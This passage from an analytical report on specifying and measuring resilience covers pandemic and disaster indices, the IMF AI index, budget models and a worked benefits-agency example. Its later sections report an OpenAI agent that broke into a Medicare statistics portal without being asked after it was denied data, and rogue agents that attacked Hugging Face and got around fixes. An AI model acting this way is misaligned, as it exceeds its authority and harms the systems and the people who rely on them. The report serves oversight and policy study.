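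*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and adjusted it for under-reporting and age. According to the summary on the GHS Index website, the vast majority of countries that entered the pandemic with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared ones.

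*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of each correction. It estimates how countries' death rates 300 days after their first case varied with their scores, comparing countries with similar incomes. A ratio of 1 means no relationship, and a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths for each 10 per cent increase in the score.

| Deaths counted | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
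|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The corrections are reasonable and move the result in the direction the index's defenders expected. But the final interval still reaches 1, so the result does not rule out there being no relationship. Two of the eight people who wrote the 2023 reply, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 edition of the index. This overlap makes independent checks more valuable, though it doesn't make their analysis wrong.

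Another doubt comes from one such check, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which studied excess deaths in 59 countries. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

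Four invented countries show how this can happen. Two rich ones score 70 and 50, and each has 4 per cent more deaths than expected. Two poorer ones score 50 and 30, and each has 14 per cent more. Higher scores go with fewer excess deaths across all four, but the countries within each pair have the same excess despite a 20-point gap in their scores. The score reflects wealth, or something that comes with it, such as stable institutions.

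The check splits 59 countries into two groups, which makes a modest link harder to detect. The sample leans towards richer countries because countries needed complete death records to be included. Jang and colleagues also used the 2021 edition of the index, so they weren't strictly testing a forecast made before the pandemic.

Whether the index is good evidence therefore depends on the claim. An aid agency choosing among all countries could reasonably treat a low score as a warning. The index is much less useful to a rich country that wants to know whether raising its score by ten points would save lives. Australia's scores are fair evidence that it is better placed than most countries, but weak evidence that it would do better than Canada or Japan. The scores also concern disease, and COVID-19 did not test any country's defences against a chemical attack.

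The function matters as well. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, found support for the index as a predictor of pandemic outcomes outside islands, perhaps because islands can more easily close their borders. But its model of economic performance fitted poorly, so an index that helps to predict deaths may be of no use for a claim about jobs.

### Five indices and 67,000 local disasters

Researchers can study thousands of floods and storms, whereas a pandemic gives them only one shock. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) uses this larger number of events to test five prominent American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability. Its data cover ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012 and include more than 67,000 cases of a disaster hitting a county, $170 billion in property losses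 and 3,394 deaths.

For each index, they tested whether counties it rated as more resilient, or less vulnerable, suffered less property damage, fewer deaths and fewer official disaster declarations. They controlled for other influences where they could. When testing damage, for example, they controlled for how much property was exposed, how severe the event was and how often disasters struck the county.

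Four of the five indices passed the test for damage, three passed the test for deaths, and fewer still passed the test for disaster declarations. None passed all three. The most surprising failure was the Baseline Resilience Index for Communities, a widely cited index that combines 36 carefully chosen measures. Counties it rated as more resilient suffered more damage, even after the adjustments.

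Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the Community Disaster Resilience Index, which did pass the test on damage. So two indices can rate largely the same counties as resilient while only one has the expected relationship with damage. One index covers 736 counties across eight states and the other about 144 near the Gulf Coast, which may partly explain the different results.

Bakkensen and colleagues point out that none of the five focuses on a particular function, such as keeping transport or medical services going. The designers of the five therefore had no basis for weighting one measure more than another, and gave measures or groups of measures equal weight. Someone who wanted to know whether hospitals would stay open could have given more weight to backup power and less to home ownership.

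These tests also cover only part of what "resilience" means. Damage and deaths depend largely on how hard an event hits, and a county that loses many buildings could still rebuild quickly. Bakkensen and colleagues say they did not try to test every outcome, and mention faster economic recovery as one they left out. They also checked only whether each relationship had the expected direction and was statistically significant, so an index that passed could still be a poor guide to any single county. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019) later studied vulnerability indices in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models* and called for more validation, against a wider range of outcomes.

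### Readiness to adopt AI

The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is easy to mistake for a measure of resilience because of its name. The index scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 on how well prepared they were for AI in 2023. Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*.

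The score is the average of four parts:

- Digital infrastructure includes internet users, fixed telephone lines, the cost of going online and the reliability of the post.
- Human capital and labour market policy includes schooling, science graduates, how flexibly firms can set wages, retraining and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration includes research spending, patents, bank credit and low tariffs.
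- Regulation and ethics includes the effectiveness of government and how well the law adapts to digital business.

These are sensible things to measure if the question is whether firms and public bodies could start using AI without much difficulty. The IMF says plainly that its focus is preparedness for adoption, and it advises against using the index to rank countries because many of the indicators rest on people's perceptions. A minister who cited a high score as proof that the country could withstand AI, for example, would be misreading the index.

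The IMF counts a high share of internet users as preparedness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* counts it as vulnerability, because a society that relies on digital services has more to lose when they fail. Both choices are defensible, but for different questions. For example, the 97.1 per cent of Australians who are online can easily take up AI tools, but are also easy for criminals to reach.

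Some of the indicators do bear on resilience. Social protection, which the IMF measures by the share of people whom such schemes cover, should help workers who lose their jobs to AI. But it is one of 11 indicators in one of four parts. If each listed indicator counts equally within its part, social protection has a weight of

1/11 × 1/4 = 2.3 per cent

Fixed telephone lines are one of ten indicators in their part of the index and have a weight of 2.5 per cent. A country could abolish its social protection and regain the lost points by adding telephone lines and making its postal service more reliable.

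The scoring method adds a further complication. The IMF converts each indicator with the formula

(*x* − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Here *x* is the country's own figure, and the minimum and maximum come from the full sample of countries. If a country covers 60 per cent of its people and coverage across all countries ranges from 10 to 90 per cent, it scores (60 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.63. If the best country then reaches 100 per cent, the first country's score falls to (60 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.56, although its own coverage has not changed. A resilience claim needs a threshold that stays fixed when other countries improve.

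Readiness to adopt AI may still help a country withstand it. Richer and better-educated societies usually have more to spend on defence and recovery, and some good defences use AI. But adoption also creates the dependence that makes an outage harmful. The index does not show which effect is larger, so by Carpenter's rule the index is not an indicator of resilience to AI.

### Evidence for infrastructure, institutions and human agency

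For infrastructure, exercises are usually the best evidence. The operator of a payment network, for example, can remove one supplier at a time and count how many payments still go through. Between exercises, indicators such as the number of staff who can restore the system by hand help show whether the latest result still holds.

Records could improve too, because attacks on computer networks are common enough to study with Bakkensen's method. Researchers could score 2,000 water utilities on how quickly they install software patches and whether they can operate manually, wait two years, and compare the scores with the hours of service each utility lost. The study would need reports from utilities that came through an attack unharmed as well as from those that failed, or it would miss evidence that defences had worked.

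Institutions are harder to test with exercises. Nobody can flood a real election with fake recordings to see whether the result still reflects what voters want. Officials can rehearse parts of the response, such as correcting a false report that a polling station has closed, and measure how quickly they do it. For the rest, they depend mostly on records of how the institution handled earlier pressure, such as whether courts have ruled against the government and whether the government obeyed.

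COVID-19 gives some reason to pay attention to the quality of institutions as well as to emergency plans. Jang and colleagues found that only two of the index's six parts had a significant link with excess deaths in 2021. These were the early detection of outbreaks and what the index calls the risk environment, which includes government effectiveness, public confidence in government and inequality. Advanced and emerging economies differed most on the risk environment, with average scores of 76 and 60. The analysis allowed for economic group, but the link may still partly reflect wealth.

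Old records become less useful as AI changes how an institution works. A parliament may have rejected bad bills for a century because its members read them. If members come to rely on AI summaries, that record is weaker evidence that they would still notice a bad bill.

Evidence about human agency is the weakest. The rate at which people override AI recommendations is easy to measure, but using it as evidence breaks Carpenter's rule. The rate can fall because the AI system has improved, which may involve no loss to patients, or because doctors have stopped checking its recommendations, which is a great loss to patients.

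An exercise could distinguish between the two explanations. A hospital could mix 20 recommendations that it knows to be wrong into a month of ordinary ones, with a supervisor ready to stop any that would reach a patient. If doctors catch 18, their power to override is probably real, but if they catch only five, it is mainly a formality. The hospital could test its complaints process the same way, by submitting cases in which the original decision was clearly mistaken and counting how many get corrected.

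Nothing comparable exists for a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed measures, such as the share of corporate decisions that AI systems make, have no track record because nobody has yet observed the loss of influence they are meant to warn of. No government can temporarily hand its economy to AI as an exercise. The closest records, such as those of oil-funded states, are only analogies.

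Because of this gap, governments may be tempted to plan only for what an index already measures. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond measure* quotes the resilience researcher Garry Peterson's warning that a focus on measurement often leads to "management of what is easy to measure rather than important goals". A government that cares about agency can keep it in the plan and write "no evidence yet" beside it. It can then add narrower claims that could be tested this year, for example that any patient can get a doctor to review an AI system's decision within two days.

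## Preparing for named disturbances without becoming fragile to others

A planner who has followed the steps so far has a list of disturbances, a size for each and a budget to divide among them. Some researchers think such a list can do harm, because the money goes to the listed disturbances and the next disaster may not be one of them.

### How preparing for one danger can add to another

In a 2010 article that appears in the collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, Carl Folke and colleagues argued that making parts of a system more resilient to particular disturbances may make the system less resilient in other ways. In Europe, for example, international travel came to rely increasingly on aircraft, while ground and water transport got less attention. When an Icelandic volcano sent up an ash cloud in 2010 that passenger jets could not fly through, the travel system coped badly.

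Planners can also name a danger but underestimate its size. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) describes the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Engineers had designed the seawalls for waves of up to 5.7 metres, and the tsunami reached 14 metres. The nuclear power stations had backup diesel generators, but engineers had positioned them on the assumption that the walls would hold, so the water disabled them too. Floods, earthquakes and wildfires all have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a normal distribution would suggest, so the largest event on record is a poor guide to how large the next record-breaking event will be.

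Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, offered a general explanation of why well-designed systems can fail badly. They imagined a forest on a square grid. A spark lands on one cell, and if that cell has a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks are most likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive. The best designs have many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands where they are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, trees still covered more than 90 per cent of the forest, on average, after a spark.

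These designs do badly when conditions change. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. A single stray tree in a firebreak can let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for this combination of robustness to expected hazards and extreme sensitivity to others.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a version in which a planner divides a fixed stock of protection among different kinds of event. A stripped-down case, without their constants or their cap on the protection for any one event, shows how it works. Disturbances A and B have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the planner gives them *r*₁ and *r*₂ units of protection, 10 in total. A disturbance that meets *r* units of protection causes a loss of 1/*r*, so the expected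 loss is

*p*₁/*r*₁ + *p*₂/*r*₂

At the best split, moving a little protection from one disturbance to the other makes no difference, which requires

*p*₁/*r*₁² = *p*₂/*r*₂²

Protection should therefore be proportional to the square root of probability. If A is 81 times as likely as B, the probabilities are 81/82 and 1/82, and the best split is nine units for A and one for B. The table compares this split with two others, first when the forecast is right and then when B is actually 81 times as likely as A.

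| Units for A and B | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Expected loss if the odds are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.122 | 0.989 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.137 | 0.397 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The specialised split is the best of the three if the forecast is right. If the odds are reversed, its loss is eight times as large and about five times that of the even split.

This supports the worry about specialising, but the problem is the planner's certainty about the odds, not her naming of A and B. Suppose she allows a 9 per cent chance that the odds are reversed. The specialised split and the even split then both have an expected loss of 0.2, while the split of 7.5 and 2.5 has an expected loss of 0.16, the lowest she can achieve. She still has to name both disturbances to calculate these losses.

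The result also depends on a fixed budget. If new money pays for more protection against A, protection against B need not fall. Folke and colleagues wrote that systems that become very robust to frequent disturbances "necessarily" become fragile to infrequent ones, but the model cannot show this. Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system.

Some caution may reduce average performance very little. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, redesigned the forest for a planner who gives extra weight to large losses. In their simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the most cautious design lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.888, and no fire could destroy the whole forest. They conjectured that such designs would also do better when sparks land in unexpected places, but they did not test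 this. They also noted that caution could reduce average performance more in other models.

Preparation can also create fragility by removing an alternative, even when money is not short. A bank might respond to cloned voices by making every customer confirm their identity through an app and ending its telephone and branch checks. The bank would be safer from fraudsters, but if the app failed, nobody could get into their account. Extra safeguards also make a system more complex, and *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that the complexity that makes a system robust can itself be a source of new fragility. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, for example, the faulty update came from a company whose products are meant to keep computers secure.

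A planner can guard against this by recording what each measure removes and who relied on what was removed. If the bank had done this, it might have kept a few branches able to check passports.

### What general resilience consists of

Carpenter and his co-authors list nine conditions that support general resilience, the capacity to cope with disturbances that nobody has named, but they don't give steps for building it. The table below applies these conditions to the 12 hospitals that rely on one AI service. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

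| Condition | What it means | In the 12 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Parts that do the same job react differently to a shock | A second scan-reading service uses a different model |
| Modularity | Barriers stop a shock from spreading | Each hospital can disconnect from the shared network and keep working |
| Openness | Links to other places bring in help | Radiologists from the next region can start work here at short notice |
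| Reserves | Something remains from which to rebuild | Retired radiologists keep their licences |
| Feedbacks | Consequences reach the people whose decisions cause them | Managers who cut training must explain a failed exercise |
| Nestedness | Each problem goes to a level of organisation that suits its size | A ward handles one faulty scanner, and the region handles an outage |
| Monitoring | People share regular measurements | Hospitals publish how many scans each doctor reads without AI |
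| Leadership | Somebody can define the problem and bring people together | A named doctor can suspend the AI service at night |
| Trust | People cooperate when they are unsure what is happening | Hospitals tell one another early about mistakes |

None of these entries depends on knowing what will go wrong next, but they can conflict. The connection that lets radiologists in the next region see the scans could also let malware in. Carpenter and his co-authors describe the balance between modularity and openness as a research frontier, so they cannot tell the health board how many connections to keep.

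They also acknowledge that only a few case studies show how well such measures work over the long run, and that nobody knows how wide a range of disturbances general resilience covers. Diversity, for example, might help with one class of problems but do little for another. They accept that further investment may sometimes cost too much to be justified.

General resilience still benefits particular people. If all the retired radiologists live in the city and cannot travel, they are a reserve only for city patients. The board may leave the disturbance unspecified, but that is no reason to leave the system, its function or the people it serves unspecified.

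### Can a system be resilient to something unknown?

The risk analyst Haimes (2009), in *On the Definition of Resilience in Systems*, held that resilience has no meaning without a stated threat. On his view, nobody can answer the question "How resilient is this network?", because the network may recover quickly from one attack and never recover from another. In a companion paper, *On the Complex Definition of Risk*, he argued that analysts must work out the consequences separately for each scenario, based on the threat, the state of the system and the time of the event.

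Aven (2011), in *On Some Recent Definitions and Analysis Frameworks for Risk, Vulnerability, and Resilience*, objected that this approach includes uncertainty in the definition of risk but not in those of vulnerability and resilience, and proposed including it in all three. In his framework, people can judge how a system might fare under any event, including types nobody has yet seen, and how unsure they are about that judgment.

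In a chapter for the International Risk Governance Center's guide to resilience, Aven (2018) pointed out that a manager can add redundancy, such as a spare system, without knowing what type of event will make it necessary or how likely that event is. Linkov (2018) argued in the same guide that complex, interconnected systems face more threats than experts can confidently identify. Analysts should therefore study the characteristics of the system itself rather than wait for a full list of threats.

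Haimes is right that resilience should be measured separately for each kind of disturbance. The 12 hospitals may cope well with an outage and badly with an intruder who alters scans, and a single resilience score would hide the difference. But Aven is also right that planners can act without knowing what will cause a failure. For example, the health board can pay for a second AI service before anyone knows why the first will fail.

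Even so, how much a spare helps depends on what goes wrong. Suppose each of two AI services is down on 2 per cent of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of days. But if both rent computers from the same cloud provider, and its failures account for half the days each service is down, both are down on at least 1 per cent of days, or 25 times as often. The backup generators in Japan had a similar shared weakness, because they depended on the same walls.

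Much of the disagreement goes away if a planner specifies the effect of a disturbance but not its cause, as in the hospitals' target for a three-day loss of the AI service. That target is specific enough for Haimes to measure, and it covers causes nobody has thought of, as Aven wanted. British regulators already ask banks to set their impact tolerances this way.

This method fails when nobody has imagined the effect. For instance, no one foresaw that changes in how farmers fed their animals would lead to mad cow disease. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Seth Baum points out that neither risk analysis nor resilience analysis is possible when a threat is completely unknown, but that this is rare because people usually know something about what they face.

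Comparing systems can help where a general resilience score would mean little. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, proposed a definition of resilience for comparing similar systems, such as two aircraft designs, in the same set of incidents. The health board could put two AI services through the same 20 simulated failures and buy the one that handled them better. It would then know which is more resilient to those 20, which is useful even if it later faces a different failure.

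### When a loose word helps

Another objection is that asking for precision too early can drive away people who would otherwise work together. In a 2007 article, also reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax described resilience as a "boundary object", a shared term that different groups can each use in their own way. This vagueness lets an ecologist, an engineer and a town official begin a conversation about resilience without first agreeing on a definition.

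In American homeland security, the word "resilience" has made it possible to discuss power grids and neighbourhoods together. Limn's *Resilience and Homeland Security* explains that the word suited people who study how disruption spreads through infrastructure, because it conveys how a complex network adapts and bounces back. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security used the same word in a call for research on communities, with social network analysis as the main tool.

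Brand and Jax thought that the looser the concept becomes, the harder it is to measure or apply, and that people who agree on the word may not notice that they want different things. They wanted scientists to keep a clearly specified concept as a counterbalance to the loose usage, though they did not propose to ban it.

A bank worried about fraud, a trade union worried about jobs and a hospital worried about outages could all join an AI planning group on "resilience to AI". The loose term helps them find one another, and some might not come back if the organiser demanded a threshold and a time span at the first meeting. But suppose the group later has money for one project, and the bank proposes an AI fraud detector that would replace 200 telephone staff. The bank would call this resilience and the union would call it displacement, so the group needs complete claims before it votes on the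 money.

### Resilience as the main policy for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the best-known cases for building broad capacity in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They also think people can stay in control of it. Because experts disagree so widely about the future of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help in many futures. Their main approach is resilience, by which they mean the capacity to deal with harm, a broader sense than Holling's.

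They sort measures by how much each depends on a particular risk. Some, such as protecting a free press and fair labour markets, strengthen society in general. Others build the ability to understand and respond to AI, for example through technical expertise in government, research on AI risks and openness from developers. These would be useful even if today's ideas about the risks turned out to be wrong. Early-warning systems and defences against already identified risks are more specific.

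Their case against non-proliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands) resembles Carlson and Doyle's warning. Such a policy might reduce misuse, but they argue it would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure, because everybody would depend on a few developers. A flaw in one widely used model could then affect thousands of organisations at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and they rely heavily on defences near the target, many of which work regardless of an attack's source. In July 2025 the writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, criticised this approach in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI could improve and spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and that controlling AI systems without aligning them would not be enough once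 they were far more capable than people. If they are right, institutions may have too little time to learn from small failures before a large one.

Suppose that, in the model with two disturbances, an attacker can see how the defender has divided the ten units and always chooses the weaker target. The split of nine and one then loses 1/1 = 1 and the even split loses 1/5 = 0.2, so the defender does much better by spreading protection evenly than by specialising. But with 100 targets, an even split gives each a tenth of a unit, and the loss rises to 10. Preventing the attack at its source does not get harder as the number of targets grows.

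Recovery also requires that people can still act afterwards. A hospital can restore its records after an attack if its staff control the computers, the building and the money. A misaligned system that had taken control of all three would leave them nothing to recover with. Baum (2015) concluded that for some threats from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, reducing the probability may be more effective than increasing resilience.

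Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is not the same as power. An AI system needs access, money and authority to cause a catastrophe, and people can limit all three. This answer is good as long as people do limit them, but weaker if competition leads companies and governments to hand over more control each year, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The two sides narrowed their disagreement in a joint article in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project). They agreed that very capable general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems should not yet control critical systems, and that governments need to better understand what developers are doing. They still disagree mainly about how soon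 such AI could arrive and how fast it would spread.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. The company recovered without knowing whose agents had attacked it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in ordinary security. But no person had directed the agents, and they got around OpenAI's first repairs within days, which is closer to what the critics fear. The incident does not settle the question, because these agents left enough evidence for people to stop them and work out what had happened, and a more capable system might not.

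The doubt also applies to Jackson's latecomer nation, which overtakes an AI pioneer by having lower costs year after year. This works when accidents are survivable, but one catastrophe that a country could not recover from would end the race before the latecomer's lower costs put it ahead.

### A rule for dividing the effort

A planner can use these arguments to divide a budget in four steps:

1. Pick out any disturbance that could leave nobody able to respond, and pay first for reducing the chance that it happens.
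2. From what remains, set aside a share for general capacity before anyone bids for it.
3. Divide the rest among the named disturbances, and give the less likely ones more than their odds alone would suggest.
4. For every measure, write down what it removes, and prefer measures that help against several disturbances.

The square-root result gives a starting point for the second step. Let *u* be the share of future serious disruptions that the planner expects to be missing from her list. If A stands for everything on the list and B for everything else, the share of the budget for general capacity is

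√*u* ÷ (√*u* + √(1 − *u*))

If she expects one disruption in ten to be missing from the list, she should put a quarter of the budget into general capacity. The share rises to a third if she expects one in five to be missing, and falls to about 9 per cent if she expects one in 100.

She can estimate *u* from past plans. Suppose a health board reviews its last 20 serious disruptions and finds that the plan in force at the time had named 18 of them. It would then estimate *u* at 2/20, or one in ten, and set aside a quarter.

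The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases. The true share could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 per cent, which would put the budget share between about 10 and 40 per cent. AI may also bring new kinds of disruption, in which case past plans will make the list look more complete than it is.

The formula also assumes that a dollar spent on general capacity protects against unlisted events as well as a dollar spent on specific defence protects against listed ones. If it protects only half as well, the same reasoning calls for more general capacity to make up the difference. If it does almost nothing, the money is better spent elsewhere. The few long-run case studies are not enough to show how well general capacity protects.

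General capacity is easy to cut because nobody can name the specific disaster it is for. A hospital that has gone five years without a surprise will be tempted to use its spare staff to shorten waiting lists. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for general capacity gives some protection against this, as do exercises whose scenario an outsider has chosen and kept secret. If the staff cope with three very different surprises, the board has some evidence that its spending has produced general capacity.

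People will disagree about the judgment that the first step requires. Scott Alexander would include advanced misaligned AI in that step and spend heavily on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most of the money for the other steps, and would object to prevention that concentrates AI in a few companies. The planner can still look for measures that both sides accept, such as openness from developers and not giving AI control of critical systems, and pay for those first.

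## A worked specification for a public benefits agency

Suppose a minister tells a benefits agency to become "resilient to AI". That could mean resilience to intruders who redirect payments, to a rush of claims from people who have lost their jobs, or to software that wrongly cuts somebody's income. The agency could prepare well for one of these and fail at the others, so the aim needs at least three separate claims, each following the template.

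The agency is invented, and its figures are illustrative. It pays 400,000 people every fortnight, or 40,000 each working day. It receives about 10,000 new benefit claims a week, and its staff can decide 11,000. Two of the three resilience claims draw on real events at Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits and runs Medicare, its public health insurance.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

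In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a portal where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

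According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal was an old system separate from Medicare itself, and the agent broke in after the portal denied it access to certain information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, so the source of the disturbance was misalignment and its form was intrusion.

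Discovering the intrusion took much longer than the intrusion itself. The dates below are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
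| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office has learned of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. It then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also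 told the committee that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes its plan for a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that do not report incidents quickly. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. The government has not released the full review. The federal police said in November that they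 had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

### Protecting the payment portal

The Medicare incident did little direct harm, and Kwon called the method "not super-sophisticated". An old statistics website is also weak evidence about the defences of a payment system. But the incident shows that an obvious way for the agency to write the claim, "payments will continue during an intrusion", is incomplete. Medicare's payments continued throughout those 84 days, so the claim would have held even though an intruder entered and left undetected.

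In a payment system, an unseen intruder could change the accounts that money goes to. Suppose one redirects 50 payments each working day. The other 39,950 still arrive, so the agency gets 99.9 per cent of them right and would easily meet a threshold of 99 per cent. If it took 84 days to notice, or 60 working days, the intruder would have taken

50 × 60 = 3,000 payments

If the agency noticed after one day, the loss would be 50. The claim therefore needs a limit on how long a wrong payment can go unnoticed:

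> The payment portal (S) pays people the right amount into the right account (F). At least 99 per cent of each day's payments are correct, the portal never closes for more than 24 hours, and staff find and stop any redirected payments within one working day (q). This holds until the end of 2028 (T) for everyone entitled to a benefit (G), when up to 700 cooperating AI agents from any source attack for five days and change their methods as staff respond (D, m).

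The attack size in the claim is based on the attack on Hugging Face, because the Medicare incident involved only a single agent. The claim also doesn't rely on a warning from the developer. Australia may soon require such warnings, but a criminal running an open model would not send one.

The agency could test the claim by hiring a security team to attack a copy of the portal and redirect some test payments. It should also count its telephone line as part of its defences, since people whose money hasn't arrived will ring to ask why. If they give up after three hours on hold, the agency loses one of its best ways to detect redirected payments.

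Services Australia would have had trouble supporting such a claim. *Management of cyber security incidents*, an audit by the Australian National Audit Office, found that the agency was not well placed to keep operating or recover from a disaster after a significant cyber incident. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. After the Medicare incident, the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

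### A surge of new claims

For the second claim, suppose AI displaces enough workers to raise new benefit claims by half, from 10,000 to 15,000 a week. This is a planning assumption, not a forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement in payroll data up to June 2026.

> The claims service (S) decides new claims and makes the first payment (F) within three weeks (q), for people who have lost their income (G), when new claims rise to as many as 15,000 a week for up to 26 weeks (D, m), at any time before the end of 2030 (T).

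The agency starts with 5,000 claims waiting. During the surge 15,000 arrive each week and staff decide 11,000, so the backlog grows by 4,000. If staff take claims in the order they arrive, someone who applies at the end of week *n* will wait

(5,000 + 4,000*n*) ÷ 11,000 weeks

| End of week | Claims waiting | Wait for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.5 weeks |
| 4 | 21,000 | 1.9 weeks |
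| 7 | 33,000 | 3.0 weeks |
| 8 | 37,000 | 3.4 weeks |
| 26 | 109,000 | 9.9 weeks |

The wait reaches exactly three weeks at the end of week 7, so the agency crosses its threshold in week 8. People who apply that week will be the first to be paid late, but their payments don't become overdue until week 11. An agency that watches only for late payments would learn of the problem three weeks later than one that tracks its backlog.

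The long waits would also outlast the surge. Once claims fall back to 10,000 a week, staff can reduce the backlog by only 1,000 a week. It would take (109,000 − 33,000) ÷ 1,000 = 76 weeks, or nearly a year and a half, for the wait for new applicants to return to three weeks or less.

To keep its promise for all 26 weeks, the agency needs to decide *c* claims a week, where

5,000 + 26 × (15,000 − *c*) ≤ 3*c*

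This gives a *c* of about 13,621. If each trained person decides 25 claims a week, the agency needs 105 more staff from the first day. If it starts training them when the surge begins and training takes six weeks, the backlog reaches 29,000 by the time they start work, and the agency needs 133 more staff. A reserve of former staff who could return at once would save money during a surge, although keeping their training up to date also costs money.

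The calculation treats every claim as equally difficult, but a claim from somebody with three part-time jobs may take longer to assess than one from somebody who has lost one full-time job. Managers under pressure could improve their average by dealing with the easy claims first, so the promise of three weeks should apply to difficult claims too.

### Robodebt

Both claims could hold at an agency that was taking money from people who owed it nothing. Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, did this between 2015 and 2019 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

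People on benefits had to report their income each fortnight, and their payments depended on it. The scheme compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the scheme could divide the yearly income by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for every fortnight. It used a fixed rule and simple division, with no advanced AI.

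The division goes wrong when income is uneven. Take an invented worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the calculation says that she should have received A$400 less each time. It gives her a debt of

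13 × A$400 = A$5,200

although she was paid correctly.

To clear herself, she would have to find payslips, possibly several years old. Automation had made it easy for the agency to question people, but answering was still slow and difficult. At its height the scheme sent out roughly 20,000 letters a week, about as many as staff had previously handled in a year. When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a legal settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

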